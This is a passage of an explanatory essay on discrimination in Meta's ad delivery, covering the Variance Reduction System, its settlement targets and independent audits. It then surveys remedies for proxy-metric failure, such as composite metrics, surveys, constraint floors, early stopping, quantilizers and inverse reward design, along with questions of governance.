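Fewer women than men may be qualified for lumber work. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann therefore compared ads for jobs that need the same qualifications at companies with different shares of men and women on staff. For example, they advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where nearly all drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to an audience with a larger share of men than the Instacart ad's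 audience. The researchers found similar gaps for software engineers and sales staff on Facebook, but none on LinkedIn.

Differences in qualifications cannot explain these gaps, but differences in interest might, since men may be more eager than women to work at a company where they expect to find other men. The audit shows that Facebook's system reproduced the existing make-up of each workforce, but not how much applicants' preferences contributed.

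### The housing case

Meta first tried to solve the problem by removing information. After a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, it took away options for targeting particular groups with housing, job and credit ads, and it required any location targeting in these ads to cover a radius of at least 15 miles. It also replaced a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's customers with Special Ad Audiences, which ignored age, gender and ZIP code. Sapiezynski and others audited the new tool and found that the bias persisted. Online behaviour is related to gender and race, so a model can produce an uneven audience without using either.

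In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing and in ads for it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, the suit was the government's first over algorithmic bias under the act. The complaint challenged Meta's options for targeting ads by personal traits, its tool for finding similar people, and the algorithms that choose which members of an audience see a housing ad.

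The government settled with Meta on the day it filed the suit, and a court approved the agreement on 27 June. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* page lists the terms. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the act then allowed and about 22 seconds of its 2024 revenue. It stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing and agreed to build a system to reduce the disparities in delivery.

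### The Variance Reduction System

Meta named the result the Variance Reduction System (VRS) and launched it in January 2023. "Variance" here means the gap between who could have seen an ad and who did, not the statistical variance used earlier. Meta describes the process as follows.

1. The advertiser labels an ad as housing, employment or credit. The system estimates the eligible ratio, each group's share of the impressions that people in the chosen audience recently received from all ads.
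2. The ad runs without any adjustment until it has won a set number of impressions, k.
3. The system counts those impressions by group, adds some random noise to the counts, and calculates the delivery ratio, each group's share of this ad's impressions.
4. It compares the two ratios.
5. A model called the controller adopts a strategy for the next k impressions. In each auction it decides whether to boost the ad by changing its pacing multiplier, a factor that normally speeds up or slows down an ad's spending.
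6. The system counts again, and the cycle repeats until the campaign ends.

Because the first step counts impressions, people who see more ads count for more. If an audience has 500 men who each see 20 ads a day and 500 women who each see 30, the eligible ratio is 60% women.

The comparison in step 4 uses the formula

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

which gives the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to make the ratios match. Suppose the eligible ratios are 60% white, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, and the delivery ratios are 72%, 8%, 12% and 8%. The differences are 12, 7, 3 and 2 points, which add up to 24, so the variance is 12%.

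The controller receives a numerical summary of the ads and posts a person has interacted with, along with the latest overall gaps, but not the person's gender or race. Engineers train it in simulations that apply boosts at random and reward it when the gaps shrink, so it learns which kinds of user to boost an ad for. Meta says these summaries probably correlate with demographic traits to some extent, and the method would be unlikely to work if they didn't.

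In the job ad example, the controller must multiply the ad's $15 score by more than 1.2 for it to beat the $18 rival when the viewer is a woman. The controller's goals can also conflict. Showing the ad to a white woman may narrow the gender gap but widen the racial gap. Fairness, too, consists of several values, and somebody must decide how much weight the system gives each one.

Meta takes gender from what users report. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a white American is three times as likely as a Black American to live in a certain ZIP code. Someone with that surname in that ZIP code then has an estimated 25% chance of being Black and a 75% chance of being white.

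Meta assigns each person to the racial group with the highest estimated probability, provided that probability is at least 50%. If 100 people each have a 25% chance of being Black and at least a 50% chance of being white, about 25 of them are Black, but the system would count all 100 as white. Adding up the probabilities would give the right total. In practice, errors in different neighbourhoods partly cancel out, but the estimates can still hide part of a disparity.

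The noise in step 3 provides differential privacy, which keeps the published counts from revealing much about any one person, but it also makes small counts unreliable. If 9 of 15 impressions went to women and the noise can add or subtract up to 2, the measured share may be anywhere from 47% to 73%. A larger k makes the noise matter less but gives the system fewer chances to correct itself. With a k of 15, an ad with 15,000 impressions allows 1,000 rounds, and one with 150 allows 10. Meta accepts that privacy makes the system somewhat less effective.

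### The targets

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that it had agreed on targets with Meta. Under these targets, variance must stay below 10% for a set share of housing ads and below 5% for a smaller share.

| Variance allowed | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, up to 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, up to 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
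| Estimated race, up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The consultancy Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Austin, Meta's head of civil rights, reports that Guidehouse's first two reviews confirmed the company had met the targets then in force. He also says that Meta extended the system to US job and credit ads that year, which the settlement did not require, and announced it for housing and job ads in Canada.

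### What the targets left out

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined both the targets and the system. They point out that the reviewer, which Meta pays, recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies. It runs no test ads and receives no information about costs. Its approval therefore shows that the reported figures meet the targets, but is little evidence of whether more people hear about homes.

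The targets count impressions, but a person looking for a home cares whether she sees the ad at all. If the eligible ratio is even, the variance is zero even when 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times.

The targets also allow levelling down, in which a platform closes a gap by taking something from the better-off group and giving nothing to the other. If an ad reaches 900 men and 500 women, the platform can close the gap by showing it to 400 fewer men, which makes no woman better off. The agreement does not require platforms to keep the total number of impressions the same.

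The third problem is that every ad counts equally, however many impressions it has, so a platform could meet the targets with small ads and leave the large ones alone. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues used nearly 33,000 political ads, with 1.3 billion impressions in total, as a stand-in for housing ads. The 10% target for race allows Meta to leave out 19% of ads. If it chose them at random, about 19% of impressions would fall outside the limit, but if it chose the largest ads, 78.9% would.

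They found no evidence that Meta did this. Meta expected the system to work better on large ads, since these give it more rounds to correct itself. But Imana and colleagues recommend that the reviewer use its totals for each ad to check whether the ads that miss the target are mostly large.

Each of these gaps is a small example of the pattern that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved for proxies in general. The agreement measures shares, so the number of people reached can fall and the price of reaching them can rise without affecting the measure.

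### Thirty-six pairs of ads

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS in practice by running each ad twice, once with it and once without. They could not use real housing ads, because Meta may reject those that lack the housing label, so they took ads for other things and labelled one copy of each as housing, which switches the VRS on.

The researchers ran six ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, an insurance product and a financial product. They expected the hair ad to reach mostly Black women and the golf ad to reach mostly white men. Each copy of an ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, and each had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. The two copies in a pair went to separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other. Six ads, two traits (gender and race) and three repetitions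 made 36 pairs.

The system reduced variance. By race, all 18 ads without it had a variance above 10%, while with it all 18 were below 10% and 15 were below 5%. By gender, 15 of 18 ads were already below 5% without the system, so there was less to improve.

On average, the system also reduced an ad's reach by 9.82% compared with the same ad run without it, and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. An employer who would have reached 1,000 people therefore reached about 900 for the same money. In four of the six comparisons for the hair-product ad, the system reached fewer people in both groups (levelling down).

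Labelling the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad had much less effect than labelling it as a housing ad. Without the system, 60–65% of the people who saw it were Black. With the housing label the share was 43–44%, close to the estimated eligible ratio of 42%, but with the job and credit labels it was still 55–60%. This test used a single ad and three audiences, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. It still suggests that Meta applied looser standards where no court was overseeing it, including to job ads, where most of the earlier audits had found the problem.

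One weakness of the evaluation is that the researchers could not see the eligible ratios. They estimated them by averaging the results of all the ads that ran with the system, which assumes that the system hits its target on average. That is part of what they wanted to test. They could partly check the estimates against the uploaded names that Meta had matched to real accounts. The numbers matched were uneven across groups, and 43% of the matched people were Black and 45% were men, almost exactly what the estimates implied.

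The housing label may do more than switch on the VRS. Meta says it also removes sensitive inputs from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads. Removing them could make click predictions less accurate and raise costs even without the VRS, so it may explain some of the 12%. The distinction makes no difference to an advertiser, because the label triggers both changes.

### Splitting the budget

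Imana and colleagues compared the VRS with a much simpler method. They divided the $20 into four budgets of $5, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and ran a separate campaign for each. In another 36 comparisons, the separate campaigns usually reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Advertisers can also understand this method, whereas Meta does not tell them how the VRS changed their bids or what that cost them.

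From this they conclude that Meta's design causes the higher cost and that fairness does not require it. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that fairness can cost less than it does under the VRS. When one group is more expensive to reach, an even audience has to cost more than the cheapest one. In the first job example, $180 bought 15,000 impressions with the cheapest audience and 12,000 with an even one, whatever method the platform used.

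Splitting the budget evenly also equalises spending rather than exposure. In the same example, $90 buys 7,500 impressions for men and 5,000 for women. Imana and colleagues acknowledge this, and present the method as proof that better designs exist rather than as a finished solution.

Splitting the budget also faces a legal obstacle. Housing advertisers are not allowed to target by race or gender, so Meta would have to split the budget for them, using its estimates of people's race. That would openly treat people by group, whereas the VRS adjusts delivery without giving the controller each person's group. According to Meta's paper, the law may rule out using demographic traits directly, even when this would make outcomes more equal.

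Upturn, an advocacy group, has turned the findings into minimum standards for any such system. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) asks for equal reach instead of equal impressions, a ban on levelling down, coverage of large ads, and data that outsiders can check. She also objects that the VRS covers only race and gender under the settlement, so it does nothing for people disadvantaged in ad delivery because of disability, national origin, or a combination of traits. Two of the researchers behind the evaluation gave her feedback, so the standards do not independently confirm its findings.

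### After the court's oversight

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Meta has not clearly said publicly whether the VRS still runs. Austin's page, which the company updated three times in 2023, carried no notice in July 2026 that the system had ended. Meta's *Introducing Graph API v26 and Marketing API v26* (2026), published a month after the deadline, does not mention the VRS. It still treats housing, employment and financial ads as a special category in which some advertisers must state whether they use the automatic audience tool.

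The targeting rules therefore remain in place now that the oversight has ended, but it is unclear whether the correction of ad delivery does. Outsiders can find out only by running paired ads again. Federal pressure has also weakened, since an executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that are neutral on paper but have unequal effects.

Two European equality bodies have found that Meta discriminated by sex in how it showed job ads. The campaign group Global Witness ran job ads on Facebook in several countries without targeting them by gender, and took the results to national authorities. In the Netherlands, more than 95% of the people who saw its ad for a receptionist were women. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights reached its finding in February 2025. In October 2025 the Défenseur des droits, the French equality body, found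 indirect discrimination, which means that a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. It recommended that Meta make delivery of job ads non-discriminatory. Meta disagreed with the French decision.

Neither body can force Meta to comply, but their findings matter because they hold the platform responsible for uneven delivery even when the advertiser has chosen neutral settings. Unlike the US settlement, the findings do not set a numerical standard for how even delivery must be. Copying the VRS would also be difficult in Europe, where Meta says it is unclear what legal basis would let it process data on race to measure fairness.

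### Three ideas of fair delivery

All of this assumes that the people who see an ad should resemble the people who could have seen it. Meta agreed to that baseline with the government, but asks in its paper whether it is the right one. At least two other baselines are possible.

Suppose an audience is half men and half women, and 120 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified electricians. An employer can afford to reach 80 of these electricians, and the platform knows which people are qualified.

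| Rule | Men reached | Women reached | Share of qualified men | Share of qualified women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure for men and women | 40 | 40 | 33% | 100% |
| Equal exposure among the qualified | 60 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted interest, nine men to one woman | 72 | 8 | 60% | 20% |

Under equal exposure, a qualified woman is three times as likely to hear about the job as a qualified man. People who think women have been kept out of the trade may accept this as a remedy, while those who think fairness means treating similar applicants alike will prefer the second rule, which is closer to how employment law compares candidates.

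Whether these two rules conflict depends on what the platform knows. If it cannot tell who is qualified and picks people at random within each gender, equal exposure also gives qualified men and women the same chance. Platforms often know little about qualifications, which is a practical argument for equal exposure. The second rule also treats the current number of qualified women as fixed, though an ad for training could help increase it.

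One reason to show job ads based on interest is that, as Meta points out, an ad shown to people who do not want the job may displace an ad for a job they would have liked. A woman with no interest in electrical work gains nothing from being shown an ad for it to balance the audience by gender. But the platform predicts interest from past clicks, which depend partly on what it has already shown people. Interest can also reflect earlier inequality. In Meta's example, women may express less interest in physics because they have had fewer role models.

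Asking users what they want to see could weaken this objection. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users switch off predicted relevance for ads about homes, jobs and credit while keeping it for other ads, and Ebadolahi wants platforms to act on what users say they want. Meta also asks whether stated preferences should change the answer. Acting on these preferences would let a woman who has never clicked on an ad for electrician jobs ask to see such ads, but she would have to know that she might want to.

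Some unequal delivery fails all three tests. In the first example, men and women clicked equally often, and we can suppose they were equally qualified, yet only men saw the job because advertisers of other things paid more for women's attention. Lambrecht and Tucker's ad reached fewer women although women were more likely to click. The only remaining defence of such delivery is that the advertiser got more impressions for its money. Meta says it is hard to separate the effects of competition from those of interest, so it built the VRS to reduce every gap regardless of cause. That includes gaps that nobody defends as fair and some that a supporter of the third rule would have kept.

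## Ways to keep several values in the decision

Meta's Variance Reduction System could correct uneven ad delivery because a legal settlement had already defined evenness numerically. Other remedies for proxy failure also depend on measurement, to varying degrees. A few work only if the platform knows how satisfied people are with every ad, while others need only an occasional survey or a rough sense of whether things are getting better or worse.

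### Building a composite from past experiments

When a company tests a change on some of its users, it usually has a week or two to decide whether everyone should get it. The outcome it cares about most, called the north star metric, often moves too little in that time to give a clear result. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a faster substitute from records of earlier tests. The team, most of whom work at Google, applied the method to a large recommendation system whose north star was the number of daily active users.

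They judge a candidate measure by two properties. Sensitivity is the share of past experiments in which the measure changed by a statistically significant amount. Directionality is how well its early changes match later changes in the north star. Across 70 measures and more than 300 experiments, the more sensitive measures tended to correlate less strongly with the north star. Early changes in daily active users correlated most strongly with later ones, but daily active users was also the least sensitive measure.

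A composite is a weighted sum of several measures. To find good weights, the team divided the range of sensitivity into 14 bands and searched each band for the weights with the highest correlation. This gives a short list of undominated composites, from which people choose one using their knowledge of the product.

Over the next six months the team tried its composite on more than 500 new experiments. The composite was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term north star. When the long-term number of users changed significantly, the composite had detected the change 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star. It never gave a significant result in the wrong direction in these experiments, though it did so in less than 1% of experiments in other analyses.

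Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two properties in one formula:

quality = alignment ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

Alignment is the correlation between a change's true effect on the measure and its true effect on the long-term outcome. Signal is how much the true effects on the measure vary between experiments, and noise is the variance of the error in the current experiment. Noise shrinks as more people take part, so the best measure depends on the experiment's size, as these invented figures show.

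| Measure | Alignment | Noise ÷ signal with 1 million people | Quality | Noise ÷ signal with 16 million people | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Videos finished | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.49 |

Alignment is hard to estimate because both measurements come from the same people. If the group that gets a change happens to include more enthusiasts, clicks and return visits will both be higher in that group, even if the change affected neither. In one simulation by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2 and the errors have a correlation of 0.7, so the raw results have a correlation of about 0.53. The researchers use a statistical model to separate the true effects from the errors.

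On 307 real experiments, the new composite scored 0.67 on correct detections minus wrong-direction ones, compared with 0.61 for a composite that used the same weights for every experiment. Its quality was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the fixed one. Under the model's assumptions, this means that the new composite moves in the same direction as the true long-term effect about 60% of the time, and the fixed one about 59%. Many of those effects are tiny, so a wrong sign often matters little, but the improvement is still modest.

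Netflix compared whole decision rules using the method in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how much a company would have gained by using a given rule for all its past tests. Adding up the winning versions' recorded gains would exaggerate the total because some versions win by luck, so the researchers pick each winner using some of the test's users and measure its gain on the rest. Over 123 past tests, they estimated that a rule using a new composite would have raised the total gain in the north star by about 33%. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, which falls short of the usual standard of evidence, but Netflix adopted the rule.

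These methods learn from randomised tests, so their evidence about cause and effect is stronger than that of DCEO, the Alibaba system that learned from ordinary records. They still assume that future changes will resemble past ones. Chou and colleagues give clickbait as an example of a misleading proxy. People who click more may also be more likely to keep their subscriptions, but a change that only adds clickbait will not make anyone stay. Zito and colleagues recalculate their weights every five or six months. They also recommend a holdback, a group of users who receive none of the changes launched because of the composite, so that the company can later check the combined effect of those changes.

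Their team also added some promising measures to the recommendation system's training. That led to several improvements, but because the system is now trained to raise those measures, old experiments may no longer show what a rise in them means. The north star metric is also a proxy. Daily active users can rise because people enjoy a service or because they can't stop using it, and a composite built to predict that number will reward both.

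### Asking people directly

Surveys can distinguish enjoyment from habit. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, explains that the company asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts their watch time as valued only if they give four or five. Most people don't answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict their ratings and holds back some real answers to test the predictions. This is the company's own account of its method, and it doesn't show that viewers became more satisfied.

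Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel reported in the New York Times in November 2020 that Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, then trained a model to move the bad ones down the feed. People saw fewer of these posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version, which left more of the posts in the feed and did not reduce visits. Facebook had the missing measure from the survey, but it still had to decide how many visits it would give up for a better feed.

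Surveys can also capture regret that comes late. Two months after the sale, a platform could ask buyers of the supplement whether it had worked. But the buyers who answer may not be representative. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 buyers are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied buyers and 4% of dissatisfied buyers answer. The platform gets 80 answers from each group and concludes that half its buyers are unhappy, when the true figure is 20%. If these response rates are the same for every product, the survey still ranks the products correctly, but the platform would deduct too much for each regretted purchase.

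People may also ask for things that do them little good. When Milli, Carroll and colleagues re-ranked Twitter posts by what users said they wanted, the new ranking contained less anger but also fewer posts from the other political side.

### Floors and the prices they imply

A designer who does not want to set an exchange rate between two values can maximise one and require a minimum of the other. Among the earlier options of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for profit and users' welfare, maximising profit with a welfare minimum of 3 selects (4, 4), which no weighted sum could select. Any minimum above 0 and up to 4 gives the same result, so the designer does not need an exact number. A minimum of 5 would select (0, 10), which makes no profit.

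Setting a floor on one value still implies a price for it. Suppose a news site shows x ads per page, readers rate their satisfaction at 10 − x, and daily profit in thousands of dollars is 8x − x²/2. Without a floor on satisfaction, the site maximizes profit by showing 8 ads and earns $32,000 a day. With a floor, the implied price of satisfaction is the Lagrange multiplier, which is the extra daily profit per point that the site would earn if it lowered the floor very slightly.

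| Floor on satisfaction | Ads per page | Daily profit | Lagrange multiplier, per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | $32,000 | $0 |
| 5 | 5 | $27,500 | $3,000 |
| 7 | 3 | $19,500 | $5,000 |

A site that valued each point of satisfaction at $3,000, and maximised profit plus that value, would also choose 5 ads. The floor and the weight lead to the same choice until circumstances change. If advertisers start paying more and profit becomes 12x − x²/2, the site with the fixed weight moves to 9 ads and satisfaction falls to 1, while the site with the floor stays at 5 ads and the multiplier rises to $7,000. A floor therefore protects readers when ads become more profitable, but it doesn't limit how much profit the site may have to give up. Satisfaction above the minimum also counts for nothing under a floor.

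Software often enforces a constraint by adjusting the multiplier, which acts as a weight on welfare. It raises the weight when welfare is too low and reduces it when welfare is high enough. This works for the news site but not for the three options, because no weight makes (4, 4) the best choice. The software would instead switch between (10, 0) and (0, 10), and could meet the floor of 3 on average by choosing the first on 70% of days and the second on the other 30%. Profit would average 7, but users' welfare would be 0 on most days. To get (4, 4), the designer has to apply the floor to each option separately.

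Companies use floors of this kind as guardrail metrics. Chou and colleagues give app crashes and customer service contacts as examples of things a launch must not make worse. A guardrail that blocks only statistically significant harm can miss gradual losses. If a test can only detect falls in satisfaction of 0.5% or more, and 20 launches each cause a fall of 0.2%, all of them may pass even though satisfaction falls by about 4% in total. Comparing users who received the launches with a holdback group that didn't would show the total loss.

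Measures used as constraints can also be gamed. A system that maximises profit above a measured floor will look for profitable options that barely pass, including some that pass only because of measurement error. Suppose 1,000 highly profitable ads each have a true welfare of 2, and the measurement error is normal with a standard deviation of 1. About 160 of them will appear to meet a floor of 3. Raising the floor to 5 would let through only one or two, but it would also block about 84% of ads whose true welfare is 4.

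The platform can also make the measure less reliable. If the guardrail is the number of complaints, the platform can make the complaint button harder to find. A floor still puts less pressure on the measure than maximising it would, because nobody gains from raising the measure once it meets the floor.

### Stopping early

If true value rises and then falls as a system raises its score on a proxy, people could stop the system near the peak. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses, to study when to stop. They knew the true reward and made each proxy by blending that reward with a random one. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward fell at some point as the agent pursued the proxy harder.

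They explain this geometrically, describing each way of behaving by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Each way of behaving is then a point in a region with flat sides. Each reward corresponds to a direction in the same space, and the angle between two directions measures how much the rewards disagree.

Imagine a woman who has to walk towards a distant goal. The proxy tells her to go north, and she knows that the true direction is within 30° of north. She walks north until she meets a wall, then follows it. If the wall runs 50° east of north, each metre takes her 0.64 metres north. Even if the goal is 30° west of north, she still gets 0.17 metres closer to it. At the next wall, which runs 70° east of north, each metre takes her only 0.34 metres north, and it could take her 0.17 metres further from the goal. She should stop there. In general, the agent should stop when

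proxy gain per unit of distance < sin(largest possible angle) × proxy gain per unit when moving straight towards the proxy

The sine of 30° is 0.5, so the agent continues at 0.64 and stops at 0.34. If the true angle is no larger than the assumed one, the true reward cannot fall before the agent stops. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward.

It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The agent stops as soon as some possible true reward would start to fall, even if most others would still rise. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. If someone assumes too small an angle, the agent may do as much harm as one that never stops. The angle can be estimated from expert judgments of the true reward, but an ad platform would need such judgments from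 readers and job seekers as well as from advertisers.

Neth considers a looser version that he calls chill optimisation. People construct the best proxy they can, let the system pursue it, and stop when they notice that things are getting worse. They only need to know whether true value is rising or falling, though even that may be hard to tell. Harm can appear late, as ad blindness did on Google, and a fall may have another cause, such as a recession or a new group of scammers. True value may also fall from the start, so the strategy doesn't guarantee any gain. Neth still finds it plausible for public policy and for AI systems that people can switch off.

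### Choosing at random from the better options

Another way to limit optimisation is to pick at random among high-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that ranks a set of ordinary actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the original set. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of picking at random from the original set, whatever the harm is and even if no one can measure it.

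In the earlier example, one ad in 1,000 was a trick ad that got more clicks than any honest ad and left nobody glad. The results below are for a very large number of ads to choose from.

| Rule | Chance of a trick | People glad on average |
|---|---|---|
| Any ad at random | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 1% | 15.1 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 10% | 16.3 |
| Random choice from the top 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

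Choosing from the top 10% gets most of the available benefit and stays safe however many ads there are, whereas the most-clicked of 10,000 ads is almost certainly a trick. But the system will often pass over an excellent honest ad. Picking the best of a small random batch has a similar effect, because with a batch of n ads, any one kind of ad is at most n times as likely to win as it would be if a single ad were picked at random.

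The guarantee depends on the starting set containing few tricks. If sellers respond until one ad in ten is a trick, the top 10% consists entirely of tricks. Tricks also accumulate over repeated choices. A 1% chance of a trick means 10,000 tricks in a million impressions, compared with 1,000 if the platform had ignored the proxy. Taylor's argument is theoretical, and a real auction that chose at random among high bidders would also change how advertisers bid.

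### Changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy which fails in the long run can work for a while, and they propose replacing it before it fails. Their rule uses how much true value one more unit of the shared resource would add if the system put it into a given feature. In their content-recommendation example, with the invented starting point used earlier, revenue and engagement quality are at 3, and diversity and well-being are at 6. Each feature takes up an amount of the resource equal to its square, so one more unit adds about 0.17 to the total through revenue or engagement quality, but only 0.08 through diversity or well-being.

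A proxy made of revenue and engagement quality is therefore right at first. Once all four features reach 5, an extra unit of any of them is worth the same, and the system should stop. If it has already raised revenue and engagement quality to 6 and let diversity and well-being fall to 3.74, the designers should switch the proxy to diversity and well-being. The guarantee assumes that the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. In the worst case, a system that might destroy diversity for almost no gain in revenue would have to be kept off from the start.

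The strongest result also requires the system to hold every feature outside the proxy constant. The proxy then consists of the features for which an extra unit is worth the most and the least.

| Step | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Adjust revenue and diversity | 5.24 | 3 | 5.24 | 6 | 19.49 |
| Adjust engagement quality and well-being | 5.24 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.97 |

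Two more adjustments, each to one feature at 5.24 and one at 4.74, bring all four features to 5 and the true value to 20, its maximum.

Neth objects that this requires measurements designers don't have, which is why they needed a proxy. To know which features matter most at each point, they must be able to measure every feature and its effect on true value, and hold constant things they may be unable to observe. The proof also relies on the compactness condition, which he considers too strict.

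The objection defeats the guarantee but still allows a rougher version. Well-being may be impractical to measure for every impression but practical to survey each quarter. Neth accepts that changing a proxy over time or using several at once can sometimes avoid failure, though a set of proxies can still miss something nobody measures.

In October 2021, Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post that Facebook had cut the weight of its angry reaction in stages, from five times that of a like to zero in September 2020. Internal data then showed that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, with no fall in their activity. The correction took about three years, and staff had raised concerns long before it was complete.

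### Treating the objective as evidence

A system could also treat its stated objective as evidence of what its designers want. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues assume that designers choose an objective that works well in the situations they have in mind. The system infers which true goals would have made that choice sensible, and acts cautiously where those goals conflict. In their main example, designers write a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, without thinking of lava. The robot later encounters lava and avoids it, because the reward doesn't indicate whether lava is harmless.

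Suppose designers chose clicks after seeing only the ads for running shoes and the warehouse job. The shoes had 20 clicks and left 16 people glad, and the job had 10 clicks and left 9 glad. The shoes score higher on both measures, so the system can't tell from the designers' choice whether they care about clicks or about how many people are glad. It then gets the ad for the slimming pill, which has 50 clicks and leaves 10 people glad. If the system gives each possible goal a 50% chance and counts a click and a glad person equally, the pill averages 30 and the shoes 18, so it picks the pill. It picks the shoes only if it is cautious enough to compare the worst cases, which are 16 for the shoes and 10 for the pill.

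Much of the method's protection therefore comes from caution, which can also make a system reject something new and good. The system must already have gladness on its list of possible goals and be able to estimate the pill's effect on it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues tested the method in simulated worlds, where they could specify the possible goals in advance. An objective is also evidence only of what the people who wrote it want. If a platform's engineers actually want clicks, a system that infers their goal perfectly will serve the platform without helping the woman reading the news.

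### Who may set, inspect and contest the objective

This is why LaCroix treats alignment as a matter of governance. He argues that a technical design cannot settle whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, or what should be given up to align it. Institutions have to manage those questions continually by deciding how to set objectives, how to evaluate systems, and how the people affected can challenge the results. He expects the problem to grow as systems become more general and reach more people, because conflicts between values and differences in power grow too. The people a system harms are often the least able to get it corrected.

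On most platforms, the company alone sets the objective, but outsiders can partly inspect it. X has published its ranking weights, and researchers have bought ads to see who receives them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to disclose the main factors behind their recommendations, offer an option that does not rely on profiling, and give approved researchers access to data. Users can therefore refuse ranking based on profiling, but they cannot vote on its weights. The US government and Meta agreed on a second objective for housing ads, which gave the public an indirect say in what the system optimizes.

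One objection is that institutions also rely on metrics that can mislead, as with hospital waiting times in England and the searches for scam ads in Japan. Neth points out that people may keep optimising a proxy for legal or institutional reasons after it has started to fail. A target in a court agreement is harder to change than a weight in a company's code, which protects the target from the company but also makes its mistakes harder to correct.

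Outside oversight can help even when the overseers' measures are imperfect, as long as those measures fail in different ways from the platform's. A regulator that surveys users will notice some harm that never appears in clicks. The benefit is smaller when the overseer depends on the company, as the reviewer of the housing settlement did for its pay and its data.

An institution can also consider a complaint about something it never thought to measure, as the Dutch and French equality bodies did when Global Witness brought them its results on job ads. But neither body could order Meta to change its objective.
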